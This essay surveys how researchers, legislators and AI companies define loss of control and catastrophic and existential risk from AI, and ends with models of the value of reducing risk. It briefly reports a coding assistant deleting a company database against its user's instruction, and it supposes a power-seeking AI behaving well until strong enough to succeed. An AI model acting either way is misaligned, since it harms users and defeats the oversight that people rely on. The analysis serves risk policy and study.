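People use "loss of control", like "doom", for events of very different sizes. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025) compares two prominent definitions. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI refers to people losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. This may already have happened, for instance when a coding assistant wiped a company's database after its user had told it not to change anything. The definition in the *International AI Safety Report* requires that AI systems operate outside anyone's control "with no clear path to regaining control". The database incident wouldn't meet this definition, since people easily regained control.

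Stix and colleagues propose three degrees instead:

- *Deviation* causes some harm or inconvenience, but people can contain it fairly easily.
- *Bounded loss of control* causes great damage, and people can contain it only with difficulty and perhaps at great cost.
- *Strict loss of control* is as severe as possible and permanent, as when humanity goes extinct.

Stix and colleagues reviewed 130 works on future AI and found 40 scenarios that matched at least one of four official definitions of loss of control. Only 12 had enough detail to estimate the economic damage. Four of the 12 ended in human extinction, and the others included engineered pandemics, a large war and failures of critical infrastructure. The least damaging would cost about $30 billion, far above the paper's $1.4 billion threshold between deviation and bounded loss of control, so every detailed scenario was at least a national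 emergency.

They place each scenario on a graph by severity, meaning how many people it harms and how badly, and by persistence, meaning how hard it is to stop. Both are sensible things to measure, but the graph doesn't separate them, because it uses the same estimate of economic damage for both. A brief disaster that does great economic damage therefore gets the same position as a longer one whose damage gradually adds up to the same total.

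The middle category also covers a wide range of economic damage, from $1.4 billion to nearly $550 trillion, the illustrative figure for an existential catastrophe. The upper limit is about 400,000 times the lower one, so a serious cyberattack and a war that killed half of humanity could both count as bounded losses of control. Stix and colleagues say that their boundaries aren't exact and that economic damage is an imperfect measure, which they chose because it was the most practical.

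A bigger limitation is that the three degrees exclude human disempowerment because it is so uncertain. Economic damage would also be a poor measure of it, because the economy might be larger than ever in a world where machines ran everything and humans had permanently lost their influence. The graph would then show little or no damage. The three degrees are useful for governments preparing for accidents and attacks, but not for distinguishing a prosperous future from an existential catastrophe in which people remain alive.

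### RAND's three routes to extinction

Most public arguments about AI and extinction don't say how everybody would die. The RAND Corporation, an American policy research organisation, examined three possible means: nuclear weapons, biotechnology, and deliberate changes to the atmosphere. According to Mediafax, citing *Nature*, RAND found that complete extinction by nuclear weapons wasn't feasible in the scenarios it studied, but couldn't rule out extinction by the other two.

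A disease that killed 99.99 per cent of the world's eight billion people would leave 800,000 alive. ConsumerAffairs' *RAND Scientist* summarises the overall conclusion as "possible but extremely difficult", with pandemics a bigger threat than nuclear war or climate change.

RAND could not rule out extinction by the biological or atmospheric routes, but that doesn't mean it considered either likely. It gave no probability for them, so its analysis can't confirm or refute Hubinger's 10 per cent. Its nuclear result covers only extinction, not a collapse from which the survivors never recover.

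RAND's most reassuring point is that an AI would need a great deal of power to act in the physical world, so people might have time to notice and stop it before the damage became irreversible. This assumes that people would still be able to stop it. If they had gradually handed their power plants, factories and armies over to AI systems, they might understand the danger but be unable to act on it. Sienicki and Sienicki therefore treat the failure of intervention as a separate step that needs its own evidence. Showing that AI could help somebody design a dangerous virus doesn't show that the virus would reach everyone, or that every attempt to contain it would fail.

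RAND's Michael Vermeer has said that some predictions of AI doom depend on so many untestable assumptions that the debate risks becoming a matter of faith. RAND's work suggests this is only partly true. Nobody can yet test how a superintelligence would behave, but researchers can study how many people would survive a nuclear war, whether humans or an AI started it.

### Does talk of extinction distract from present harms?

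Critics of the 2023 statement worried that talk of extinction would draw attention away from harm AI was already causing. Dylan Baker, a research engineer at the Distributed AI Research Institute, called it "self-serving hype disguised as raising the alarm" in Popular Science's *Big Tech’s latest AI doomsday warning*. *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (2023) asked whether extinction from AI was as pressing as the war in Ukraine or the pandemic. It argued that if industry leaders believed AI might soon wipe us out, they should immediately shut down their data centres. It also argued that most of them probably thought runaway AI was some way off.

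Coxon answered this three years later by saying that people at Anthropic do understand the stakes, but each company believes its rivals will continue whatever it does. That may explain their behaviour without justifying it. In any case, a danger that is some way off can still deserve priority now if preventing it takes a long time.

In *Existential Risk Narratives About AI Do Not Distract From Its Immediate Harms* (2025), Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested part of the claim that talk of existential risk distracts people from AI's immediate harms. They ran three preregistered online survey experiments with 10,800 participants in the United States and Britain. Participants read news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, described its immediate effects on society, or emphasised its benefits. They then said how worried they were about various dangers.

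Headlines about catastrophe increased participants' concern about catastrophic risks, while their concern about immediate harms, such as biased decisions and misinformation, stayed high. The critics' claims about ordinary readers implied that concern about immediate harms would fall. Participants were also much more worried about immediate harms than existential ones, which fits Axios's observation that Americans were turning against AI over jobs, electricity bills and data centres long before extinction became a mainstream topic.

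These experiments are good evidence against the idea that people have a fixed amount of worry, so that more fear of extinction leaves less for everything else. But they measured what people said just after reading a few headlines, so they can't show what happens after months of coverage like that of September 2026.

They also can't show how talk of existential risk affects funding or policy. A voter can easily worry about two things at once, but a foundation that spends a million dollars on preventing extinction can't spend the same million on studying biased hiring software. A parliamentary committee with time for one hearing on AI has to choose a subject. Researchers testing for distraction in funding and policy would need to compare budgets, hearings and laws with what would have happened otherwise. That would be difficult, because every kind of attention to AI has grown since 2023, and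 work on present harms may have gained money even if its share of the total fell.

### Who should we believe?

The science writer Philip Ball, in *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, objects less to the probabilities than to how the AI industry has set the terms of the debate. He finds it odd that a junior researcher's resignation could cause a panic when Bostrom and others had made the same claims for years. He thinks journalists assumed that the people who build AI must know best about its dangers, and that the companies have encouraged this by presenting their founders as geniuses whose inventions nobody else can understand.

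Ball is right about expertise. Training language models gives people no special knowledge of epidemics, nuclear strategy or how governments lose power, and an argument that AI could cause human extinction needs all of these. His claim that the industry imposed the extinction story is less convincing as history. Leslie and Bostrom wrote about machines ending humanity before OpenAI or Anthropic existed, and Krueger remembers a field in which discussing the subject could damage a career. Some of the loudest warnings also come from people who want governments to ban what these companies are trying to build. The companies may well have used the story to their advantage, but that doesn't settle whether it's true.

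Some sceptics instead trace the belief to the effective altruism movement. Zack Korman, who founded an AI security company, told Broad and Metz that too many thinkers on the subject "interpret all events in light of this story". This is a reasonable warning about bias, but people who predicted a danger before the technology existed might have been right, so it would be more useful to ask what evidence would change their minds.

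Oren Etzioni, who used to run the Allen Institute for AI, said that if he had to worry about either an AI or a virus escaping and killing millions, he would worry about the virus. But a disaster on that scale would be a global catastrophe at most, so someone could agree with him and still think AI is the greater threat to humanity's future.

Sebastian Benthall (2026), in *the potential of AI to cause human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)*, makes a more technical criticism. One standard way to break down a risk is

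*R* = *H* × *E* × *V*,

where *H* is the probability of the hazard, *E* is the value of whatever is exposed to it, and *V* is how vulnerable that is to the hazard. In the usual extinction scenario, the exposure is every human life from some early date until the Sun burns out. Benthall thinks people are far vaguer about the other two factors. If AI helps somebody create a virus that kills everyone, then the direct hazard is the virus. Whether such a virus is possible is a question for biologists, and the best protection might be better public health institutions and laws that deter anybody from making one, with or without AI.

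He adds that if such a virus is possible, somebody would probably design it eventually even without AI, so AI only brings the date forward. The Federation of American Scientists, a policy group, takes a related position in *AI Didn't Invent Existential Risk* (2026), where Angela Kellett writes that AI changes the speed and scale of existing risks rather than simply introducing a new category. She uses "existential" loosely, since her example is a weapon that could kill hundreds of thousands of people, if not millions.

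Benthall's point about public health is good, but the date can matter a great deal. Suppose AI makes a deadly virus possible in 2030 instead of 2045, and good defences take ten years to build. We would have them ready for the later date but not the earlier one. AI could also increase the number of people able to make the virus. Governments might be able to watch a hundred laboratories, but they couldn't watch a million people with laptops.

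Benthall recognises that his argument doesn't cover Hinton's greatest worry, an AI that dominates humanity for its own purposes. In that case the AI itself is the hazard. He suggests studying how human groups have dominated each other, and whether people could sabotage the energy and components that AI systems need. Both lines of study would help, although history offers no example of people resisting something much more intelligent than themselves.

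Benthall also asks what could possibly be "similarly bad" to human extinction. Greaves and Ord would answer that a permanent global tyranny could be. But Marks didn't say which outcome he meant, so a reader can't judge its probability.

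## 2022–2026: Laws and company policies set their own thresholds

Since 2022 the United States Congress, California, New York and the European Union have each written a definition of large-scale risk, and so have AI companies. Legislators have less freedom than researchers to leave terms undefined, because companies need to know which dangers they must assess and which accidents they must report. Several of the definitions use the word "catastrophic", but the harm they describe ranges from 51 serious injuries to a setback for the whole of civilisation. None of the laws defines a category of risk by the loss of humanity's potential.

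### Congress limits "existential" to extinction

The Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act became law in December 2022. Its definitions, now in the U.S. Code, limit existential risk to "the potential for an outcome that would result in human extinction". A permanent world tyranny is therefore not an existential risk in American law. A collapse of civilisation would count if it left too few survivors for the species to last, even if the last person died centuries later, but probably not if the survivors lived on at subsistence level for a million years.

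Both the tyranny and the long collapse would presumably fall under "global catastrophic risk", which Congress defined as the risk of events "consequential enough to significantly harm or set back human civilization at the global scale". The definition includes no minimum number of deaths and no condition about recovery, so a severe ten-year depression and a dictatorship that never ends could both qualify.

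The Act also defines "global catastrophic and existential threats" together, in surprisingly loose terms. The definition includes threats that may destroy critical infrastructure, a term that American law uses for systems vital to the United States. Under a literal reading, a danger to the American power grid alone could qualify. A Senate version of the bill required harm to civilisation on a global scale or human extinction. Legislators probably didn't intend the literal reading, since their examples include nuclear war, asteroids and supervolcanoes. But the Act gave the work to the Department of Homeland Security and the Federal Emergency Management Agency, which mostly plan for domestic disasters, and that may explain why the definition covers infrastructure.

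Congress asked for an assessment of these risks over the next 30 years, with a report within one year and another every ten years after that. The department asked RAND to do the assessment and published it about two weeks before Pielke (2024) described it in *Global Existential Risks* in mid-November 2024. RAND (2024) used the Act's definitions, so "existential" meant human extinction and "global catastrophic" meant significant harm to civilisation worldwide. The researchers knew that other people use these terms differently, and the report's contents list includes academic accounts of existential risk, differing interpretations of human extinction, and the role of civilisation collapse.

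RAND's choice makes sense because Congress ordered the assessment in those terms. But it means RAND's conclusions about existential risk can't be compared directly with Ord's one-in-six estimate, which covers a century and isn't limited to extinction.

### Fifty people or a billion dollars

California set a far lower bar. Its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, became law on 29 September 2025. In the text archived as AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a catastrophic risk is a "foreseeable and material" risk that a developer's most advanced AI models will materially contribute to either of these in a single incident:

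- the death of, or serious injury to, more than 50 people
- more than $1 billion of damage to property, or loss of it

The model must also do one of three things: give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; act without meaningful human oversight, either in a cyberattack or in a way that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it; or evade the control of its developer or user.

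By the academic figures from 2008, a pandemic that kills 10 million people is a global catastrophe. California's SB 53 also uses the word "catastrophic", but its threshold, counted in deaths alone, is 50, so the pandemic would be 200,000 times larger. The death of all eight billion people now alive would be 160 million times larger than the threshold. SB 53 also counts serious injuries, so an incident could pass the threshold without killing anyone.

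Nobody seems to have derived the number 50 from a theory of what makes a disaster catastrophic. An earlier draft of SB 53, which a California State Assembly committee analysed, set the threshold at more than 100 people. According to TechRepublic's *RAISE Act*, the original bill for New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act was meant to prevent "critical harm", meaning at least 100 people killed or badly hurt, or damage to property worth $1 billion or more.

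New York then adopted California's definition almost word for word. The law firm Davis Polk reports that Governor Kathy Hochul approved the bill in December 2025 on condition that legislators brought it closer to California's. She signed the amendments on 27 March 2026, according to AI Law Wiki, and *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* gives 1 January 2027 as the date the law takes effect. The shared threshold of 50 people mainly helps companies, which can apply one test in both states. It isn't independent evidence that 50 is the right number, because New York took the definition from California.

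The amended text on the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* page also specifies that a fall in share value doesn't count as property damage. Without this exclusion, an AI incident that hurt nobody but cut the value of a $100 billion company by 1 per cent might have reached the threshold.

In both states, the definition of catastrophic risk mainly determines what the largest developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million, have to write about. They must publish and follow a framework that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, but neither state bans models that pose such risks. In New York, a large developer that breaks its own framework, misleads the public about it or fails to report an incident faces a penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones.

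Developers must report accidents with far fewer than 50 casualties. If a developer loses control of one of its most advanced models and this injures even one person, the developer must tell the authorities within 15 days in California or 72 hours in New York. Both states shorten the deadline to 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The states also require companies to plan for large disasters, and requiring reports of much smaller ones is sensible if small failures give warning of large ones.

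### Europe's "systemic risk"

The European Union's AI Act regulates "systemic risk" rather than "catastrophic" or "existential" risk. A systemic risk must be specific to the capabilities of the most advanced general-purpose models, have a significant impact on the Union market, and be able to spread at scale. The impact can come from a model's reach or from harmful effects on health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The definition sets no threshold for deaths or financial losses.

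Companies can show that they comply by following a voluntary code of practice. The code's safety chapter (European Commission, 2025) lists features that can make a risk systemic, such as harm that is "difficult or impossible to reverse", including permanent harm. Companies should consider risks that include threats to democratic processes and the concentration of power.

This is the closest any of these laws comes to the idea of lost potential. If an AI helped a small group take permanent control of a country without killing anyone, the company that made it would have had some warning of the danger from the code. But irreversibility is only a "contributing" characteristic, so a risk can be systemic without it, whereas an effect on the Union market is required. Permanent tyranny would certainly affect the market, but that isn't the main reason to object to it.

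According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, the code requires providers to always assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Providers must consider concentration of power when they look for further risks, but they have more freedom to conclude that their own models don't pose that risk.

The code largely lets companies define and justify their own criteria for acceptable risk, but it sets exact deadlines for reporting accidents. A company must report within ten days if its model leads to somebody's death, and within two days if the model causes a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. A single death may be evidence of a systemic risk, even though it isn't one in itself.

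### What companies and forecasters count

AI companies set thresholds before California did, and set them higher. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework explains how the company tests its models for dangerous abilities. The April 2025 version covers "severe harm", defined as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. The first version, from December 2023, used the term "catastrophic risk" and stated that this included existential risk. The 2025 definition doesn't mention existential risk, though a disaster that killed everyone would meet it.

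Under the framework, a model's capability level is "High" if it could amplify existing routes to severe harm and "Critical" if it could open up new ones. The levels don't measure the size of a disaster, so a Critical model could threaten the same number of people as a High one. OpenAI tracks a danger only if it meets several conditions, including that the company can measure the relevant ability and that the harm would be either immediate or impossible to remedy.

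Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy ties the company's safety measures to what its models can do. The first version, from September 2023, defined catastrophic risks as large-scale devastation that an AI directly caused and that wouldn't have happened without it, such as thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Anthropic has rewritten the policy several times since. One threshold in the October 2024 version was whether a model could significantly help people with a basic technical background make and use weapons such as a deadly virus. Staff can test for that ability directly, but they can only guess how many people an attacker might kill with the model's help.

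Forecasters need even more exact definitions than companies do, because someone has to decide whether a prediction came true. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, a non-profit that studies how well people predict events, ran a tournament on threats to humanity. It defined a catastrophe as the death of more than 10 per cent of the world's population (about 800 million people today) within five years, and extinction as fewer than 5,000 people left alive.

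The five-year window excludes slow disasters. If a disease killed 1.8 per cent of the population every year, it would kill only about 9 per cent in any five years, so it would never count as a catastrophe. Yet after 20 years it would have killed about 30 per cent of the people alive at the start. The figure of 5,000 is also a compromise. A healthy group of 4,000 might recover, but using the figure means nobody has to prove that there are no survivors on a distant island.

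Estimates of the risk vary widely between these definitions. The median "superforecaster", someone with an excellent record of prediction, gave a 9 per cent chance of catastrophe by 2100 but only a 1 per cent chance of extinction. The median expert gave 20 per cent and 6 per cent. A headline that reported the chance of catastrophe as the chance of extinction would exaggerate the forecasters' estimate by a factor of nine and the experts' by a factor of about three.

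| Source | Term | People harmed | Money | Time window | Lost potential mentioned? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US Congress, 2022 | Global catastrophic risk | No figure | No figure | None | No |
| US Congress, 2022 | Existential risk | Human extinction | – | None | No |
| California, 2025; New York, 2026 | Catastrophic risk | More than 50 dead or seriously injured | More than $1 billion in property | A single incident | No |
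| EU AI Act and code of practice | Systemic risk | No figure | No figure | None | No, but the code lists irreversible harm |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Severe harm | Thousands dead or gravely injured | Hundreds of billions of dollars | None | No |
| Anthropic, September 2023 | Catastrophic risk | Thousands of deaths (example) | Hundreds of billions of dollars (example) | None | No |
| Forecasting Research Institute, 2022 | Catastrophe | More than 10% of humanity dead | – | Five years | No |
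| Forecasting Research Institute, 2022 | Extinction | Fewer than 5,000 people left | – | By a set date, such as 2100 | No |

*Time windows are those in the definitions. RAND's assessment for Congress looked 30 years ahead.*

The definitions also differ in how they weigh deaths against money. Dividing California's $1 billion by its 50 casualties gives $20 million each. The 2008 academic figures of $10 trillion and 10 million deaths give $1 million each. OpenAI's thresholds are vague, but $200 billion and 2,000 casualties would give $100 million each. I wouldn't read these ratios as anyone's view of what a life is worth, because the two figures in each pair are alternatives and the people who set them probably chose round numbers. But the differences suggest that nobody derived the thresholds from a common measure of harm.

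Research papers still use higher thresholds than state laws. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) gives several million deaths, or severe disruption of the global order, as examples of a catastrophe. An AI accident that killed 60 people would be catastrophic under California law but would fall far below those examples. The paper keeps Ord's definition of existential risk and treats such risk as a subset of catastrophic risk.

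### Why lawmakers prefer harms they can count

Legislators have good reasons to set thresholds in deaths and dollars. After an accident, investigators can usually establish how many people died, and they should get roughly the same number even if they disagree about ethics. No court could decide whether humanity had lost 60 or 90 per cent of its potential. The court might no longer exist by the time anyone knew the answer, and the judge would need a theory of what makes a future good and an estimate of how likely recovery was.

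Companies also need to know in advance what the law expects. SB 53 applies a version of this principle to who is covered. Each year, California's Department of Technology reviews the definitions of an advanced model and its developer, and it must consider whether outsiders can verify them. It doesn't have to review the definition of catastrophic risk, so the 50-person threshold could outlast several generations of AI models.

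A threshold that is easy to check can also stop measuring what legislators care about. The EU presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ calculations. In a statement on the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* page, the experts who led the drafting of the code's safety chapter warn that this threshold captured only a handful of models when the Act passed but could soon capture hundreds. They wrote the chapter for about 5 to 15 frontier companies.

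Companies must also judge whether a risk of 51 deaths is "foreseeable and material", which depends on its probability, and SB 53 gives no figure for that. A one in a million chance might be immaterial for 51 deaths and very material for eight billion, but California's definition doesn't distinguish between them. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) criticizes the law on the grounds that enforcement will depend on media reports, whistleblower tips and the state attorney general's suspicions. If that is right, outsiders will often find it hard to check whether companies are meeting their most important duties, even with a precise casualty threshold.

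Definitions with numerical thresholds cover most of the familiar routes to extinction. An AI that escaped its developer's control and killed everyone would exceed SB 53's threshold of 50 deaths. A low threshold includes every larger disaster of the same kind, so a company that took the law seriously would have to consider extinction too.

The definition leaves out harms that build up without a single large incident. If AI systems acting on their own stole $900 million in each of 20 unconnected thefts, the total would be $18 billion, but no single theft would count as catastrophic because each is below $1 billion. A regulator might treat the thefts as one incident if the same group had planned them all, but not if 20 different groups happened to use the same model.

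The most important risk that SB 53 omits is permanent disempowerment. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues describe a gradual version that could happen without any incident, deaths or damage to property, which might even become more valuable. SB 53 also excludes risks from the federal government's lawful activity. That may be a sensible limit on what a state can regulate, but a government could change the law first and then lawfully use AI to make itself impossible to remove.

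### Does "catastrophic" hide talk of extinction?

Some people who work on AI risk dislike the word "catastrophic" because it can describe a bank's loss of several hundred million dollars, so a company that promises to prevent catastrophic risks hasn't admitted that its product might kill everyone. These critics have accused Anthropic in particular of using "catastrophic" in its publications to avoid writing about extinction or disempowerment.

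The accusation is difficult to prove because we can't tell why somebody chose a word from the word alone. Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, signed the 2023 statement about extinction, and the company's researchers have since discussed the danger in public more bluntly than almost anyone. But the accusation is about official documents, where it has some merit. After OpenAI removed existential risk from its definition, the framework still covered the same disasters, but readers were less likely to think of the worst one.

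Other people prefer "catastrophic" because it lets them avoid the argument about extinction. A legislator who thinks human extinction is science fiction may still want to stop an AI from helping terrorists make a virus. An AI that can't cause even a modest disaster presumably can't end civilisation, so work on smaller catastrophes should also identify many of the systems that could cause larger ones.

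That reasoning has a serious gap. A power-seeking system might behave well until it was strong enough to succeed, because an early attack would alert people to the danger. There would then be no small catastrophe before the large one. The reasoning also fails for gradual disempowerment, which might not involve any catastrophe in the legal sense.

The best reply to the critics is that a legal duty must depend on something people can check. A law that required companies to prevent "existential risk" would probably be weaker in practice than one about 50 casualties, since a company could always argue that humanity might recover. That is a good reason to use countable thresholds to trigger reports and penalties, but not to put everything above the threshold in a single category. California's legislators wrote that they wanted care "proportional to the scale of the foreseeable risks", but SB 53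 only allows a company to set several tiers of danger and doesn't require it to. A company could meet the definition with the same precautions for an accident that injures 51 people and for human extinction.

Legislators could ask about extinction separately, as Congress did in 2022, and require companies to publish that part of their assessment separately. Disempowerment is harder to put into law, but inspectors can check parts of it before anything goes wrong, such as whether a company can shut down its model or whether a government agency still has staff who could do the work without it. The wording would need care. Apollo Research's *The Loss of Control Playbook* points out that policymakers still lack a shared understanding of what "loss of control" means in practice, although the term already appears in SB 53, the EU's code and a bill before the US Senate.

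## 2021–2026: Should preventing existential catastrophe come first?

People who care about future generations can still doubt that preventing existential catastrophe should be the first priority. They may reject the idea of human potential that the definition relies on, think that making this century safer secures less of the future than Bostrom assumed, or think that improving the future could do as much good as making sure there is one. Critics have developed all of these doubts since 2021, and several of these critics work on existential risk themselves.

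### Whose idea of potential?

Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp were working at two of the field's main institutes, the Future of Humanity Institute and CSER, when they criticized its foundations in *Democratising Risk* (2021). They argue that the field's most influential work combines three beliefs: people should use technology to outgrow their biology, a universe with more happy lives in it is better, and the effects of our choices on the distant future often matter most. They call this combination the "techno-utopian approach".

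Few people hold all of these beliefs. In one survey that Cremer and Kemp cite, under a quarter of philosophers were consequentialists, who judge actions by their results, and only some of those would want to maximise total well-being. Cremer and Kemp accept that an unusual view may be correct, but they object to letting one such view decide which dangers to humanity get attention.

They also object that Bostrom's definition puts a billion years of sustainable and equitable life without major technological progress in the same category as extinction in a nuclear war. He could reply that outcomes in the same category needn't be equally bad. But maxipok, his rule of maximising the chance of avoiding existential catastrophe, treats them as equally bad.

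Ord tries to avoid this problem by leaving open what humanity's "potential" is. He wants humanity to make itself safe and then hold a "Long Reflection", a patient discussion of what to do with its future. Cremer and Kemp think this is circular, because we can't tell whether our potential is safe until we know what it is. I think this objection is weaker than they suggest, since people can keep their options open before they know what they want, as a student can before choosing a career. But people with different values will disagree about how to keep humanity's options open, including how much surveillance to accept and whether to slow down technology.

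Cremer and Kemp acknowledge that nearly everyone wants to avoid extinction, so they recommend studying its possible causes separately from the ethics of what humanity should become. A biologist would then not need a view on space settlement to estimate whether a virus might kill everyone. This separation works well for extinction but less well for permanent tyranny, because we need some values to decide which stable societies are catastrophes. For those cases, they suggest starting with dystopias that most ethical theories would reject.

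### Who decides, and what they might justify

Cremer and Kemp also object that a small group sets the priorities. Most of the researchers worked in Oxford, Cambridge or the San Francisco Bay Area, and a few very rich donors paid for much of the work. By December 2021, Open Philanthropy had given $196 million for work on potential risks from AI, though not all of those risks were existential. The group's ideas were also reaching governments.

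One result, according to Cremer and Kemp, was that the field recommended research into making AI safe but rarely considered stopping its development. They suspected that many researchers thought technological progress was impossible to stop. As a counterexample, they cited a 1976 treaty against using weather modification as a weapon, which seems to have reduced research. Their complaint is now somewhat out of date, since by September 2026 researchers, company heads and members of Congress were publicly calling for a slowdown or a ban.

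Cremer and Kemp's warning about dangerous remedies is still relevant. In a 2019 paper, Bostrom considered what to do if a future invention made it easy for small groups to destroy civilisation. One option was for everybody to wear a "freedom tag" with cameras and microphones, monitored by officials who could send in the police. The scenario was hypothetical, but Cremer and Kemp point out that Bostrom published the idea in a policy journal with a list of policy implications.

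Governments have often used emergencies to gain power and then kept it. The United States passed the Patriot Act 45 days after the attacks of 11 September 2001, and it gave the president sole authority to launch nuclear weapons because of the threat of sudden nuclear war. If governments can justify such measures by citing terrorism or war, they could justify far more by citing human extinction. Surveillance that catches somebody engineering a pandemic could also help a totalitarian regime find people to arrest. *Governing Boring Apocalypses* (Liu, Lauta and Maas, 2024) describes the same trade-off for AI.

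Liu and colleagues add that the category draws attention to single events that could wipe out humanity. A series of less dramatic failures, such as weak institutions and public distrust, could have the same result more slowly. A government that had paid for better vaccine production might wrongly conclude that it had dealt with the problem. This is a reason to study more of the ways an existential catastrophe could happen, but preventing one could still take priority.

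In a related forum debate, *Is existential risk a useless category?*, one commenter distinguishes neglecting other problems from contributing to active harm. Neglect is part of any decision about priorities, because money spent on one cause can't go to another. Active harm is a more serious charge, but it doesn't follow from the category alone. Someone would also have to believe that it would reduce existential risk and that no moral rule forbids it.

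Cremer and Kemp want citizens' assemblies to debate policies on existential risk before governments adopt them. They argue that diverse groups make fewer mistakes, and that voters are unlikely to tolerate disasters that could kill them. Assemblies on climate change have called for far-reaching action, which suggests that ordinary people can take large risks seriously.

The difficulty with democratic control is that future people can't take part in it. The Americans whom Coleman and colleagues surveyed put most other social issues ahead of preventing extinction, so democratic control might reduce spending on prevention. Voters have a strong interest in preventing disasters that could kill them and their children, but a much weaker one in protecting people ten thousand years from now. If those people matter as much as people alive today, democracy is a good safeguard against abuse but an unreliable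 way to decide how much priority prevention should get.

### What one safer century adds

In *High risk, low reward* (2023), the philosopher David Thorstad argues that preventing existential catastrophe may be much less valuable than its supporters think, even if future lives count in full and we should maximise expected value.

He begins with a simple model that he takes from Ord. Each century that humanity survives has the same value, *v*. Each century also carries the same risk of extinction, *r*, and nothing has any value afterwards. The chance of surviving this century is 1 − *r*, the chance of surviving this one and the next is (1 − *r*)², and so on. The expected value of the future is therefore

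*v*(1 − *r*) + *v*(1 − *r*)² + *v*(1 − *r*)³ + … = *v*(1 − *r*)/*r*.

If the risk is 20 per cent a century, the future is worth only 4*v*, or four centuries of human life. If it is 0.1 per cent, the future is worth 999*v*.

Now suppose we remove a fraction *f* of this century's risk and leave later centuries as dangerous as before. Our chance of surviving this century rises by *fr*. If we survive, we get *v* for this century and *v*(1 − *r*)/*r* for everything after it, which adds up to *v*/*r*. The gain is

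*fr* × *v*/*r* = *fv*.

The level of risk cancels out, so removing all of this century's risk adds the same value whether that risk is high or low. With *r* = 0.2, the value of the future rises from 4*v* to 5*v*. With *r* = 0.01, it rises from 99*v* to 100*v*. In the more dangerous world there is more risk to remove, but the people we save are less likely to have a long future, and the two effects balance exactly.

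On this model, high estimates of risk weaken the case for prevention even more if we measure reductions in percentage points. Cutting the risk by a tenth of a percentage point adds 0.005*v* if the risk starts at 20 per cent but 0.5*v*, a hundred times as much, if it starts at 0.2 per cent. Vanderbilt University's *Vanderbilt philosopher says optimism about existential risk is central to reducing it* (2023) notes that people often assume the opposite, that high estimates strengthen the case.

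The gain may still be large by ordinary standards. Suppose a century of human life means eight billion people living a hundred years each. Cutting a 20 per cent risk by one percentage point removes a twentieth of it and adds 0.05*v*, or 400 million lifetimes. That is about five times the 80 million lives we would expect to save if only people alive now counted. But multiplying the same percentage point by Bostrom's 10¹⁶ future lives gives 100 trillion, so the value of prevention is 250,000 times smaller in this model.

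It also undermines the claim that even the tiniest cut in existential risk outranks everything else. Removing a trillionth of this century's risk would be worth a trillionth of a century of human life, or about ten months of one person's life on these figures. Thorstad observes that lifting several people out of poverty could be worth more than that.

### Bigger futures and broader protection

Thorstad considers what happens if value grows over time, since future centuries might have more people or better lives. Under linear growth, the tenth century from now is worth ten times as much as this one. Under quadratic growth it is worth a hundred times as much, and under cubic growth a thousand times. Value would grow roughly cubically if humanity spread through space in all directions at a steady speed.

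| Growth in value | Risk of 20% a century | Risk of 2% | Risk of 0.2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1*v* | 0.1*v* | 0.1*v* |
| Linear | 0.5*v* | 5*v* | 50*v* |
| Quadratic | 4.5*v* | 495*v* | 49,950*v* |
| Cubic | 60.5*v* | 73,505*v* | 75 million *v* |

*Value of removing a tenth of this century's risk.*

Growth makes prevention more valuable at every level of risk, but the estimated value is enormous only when the risk is already low. Thorstad also doubts that cubic growth will begin soon enough to matter much, partly because demographers expect the world's population to shrink.

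He then relaxes the assumption that we can affect only this century's risk. If we could cut the risk in every future century by a tenth, from 20 to 18 per cent, the gain would still be only five-ninths of *v*. Cutting it by nine-tenths, to 2 per cent, would add 45*v*. That would be a huge achievement, but humanity would still be very unlikely to survive for millions of years.

Thorstad's *Mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* (2024) argues that correcting three common errors in such calculations also brings the value of prevention well below the leading estimates. The simple model's main weakness, though, is its assumption that the risk never changes.

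### If the danger passes

Many people who think the present risk is high also expect it to fall. Carl Sagan imagined that civilisations on many planets discover dangerous technologies, and that some learn to control them and pass safely through a "time of perils". If we are in such a period, surviving this century could lead to a very long future.

Suppose the danger lasts for *N* centuries, after which the risk falls permanently from *r* to a lower level, *s*. Removing a fraction *f* of this century's risk is then worth

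*fv*[1 − (1 − *r*)ᴺ] + *fr*(1 − *r*)ᴺ⁻¹ × *v*(1 − *s*)/*s*.

The first part is the gain during the dangerous period, which is at most *v*. The second is the extra chance of reaching safety multiplied by the value of the safe future.

For example, suppose the risk is 20 per cent a century for two centuries and 0.1 per cent a century afterwards. Removing a tenth of this century's risk raises our chance of surviving it from 80 to 82 per cent. Our chance of surviving the next century would still be 80 per cent, so our chance of reaching safety rises by 1.6 percentage points. The safe future is worth 999*v*, so the total gain is about 16*v*. If the risk stayed at 20 per cent a century, the gain would be 0.1*v*.

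| Risk per century afterwards | Danger lasts 2 centuries | 10 centuries | 50 centuries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6*v* | 0.4*v* | 0.1*v* |
| 0.1% | 16*v* | 2.8*v* | 0.1*v* |
| 0.01% | 160*v* | 26.9*v* | 0.1*v* |

*Value of removing a tenth of this century's risk, if the risk is 20 per cent a century during the dangerous period.*

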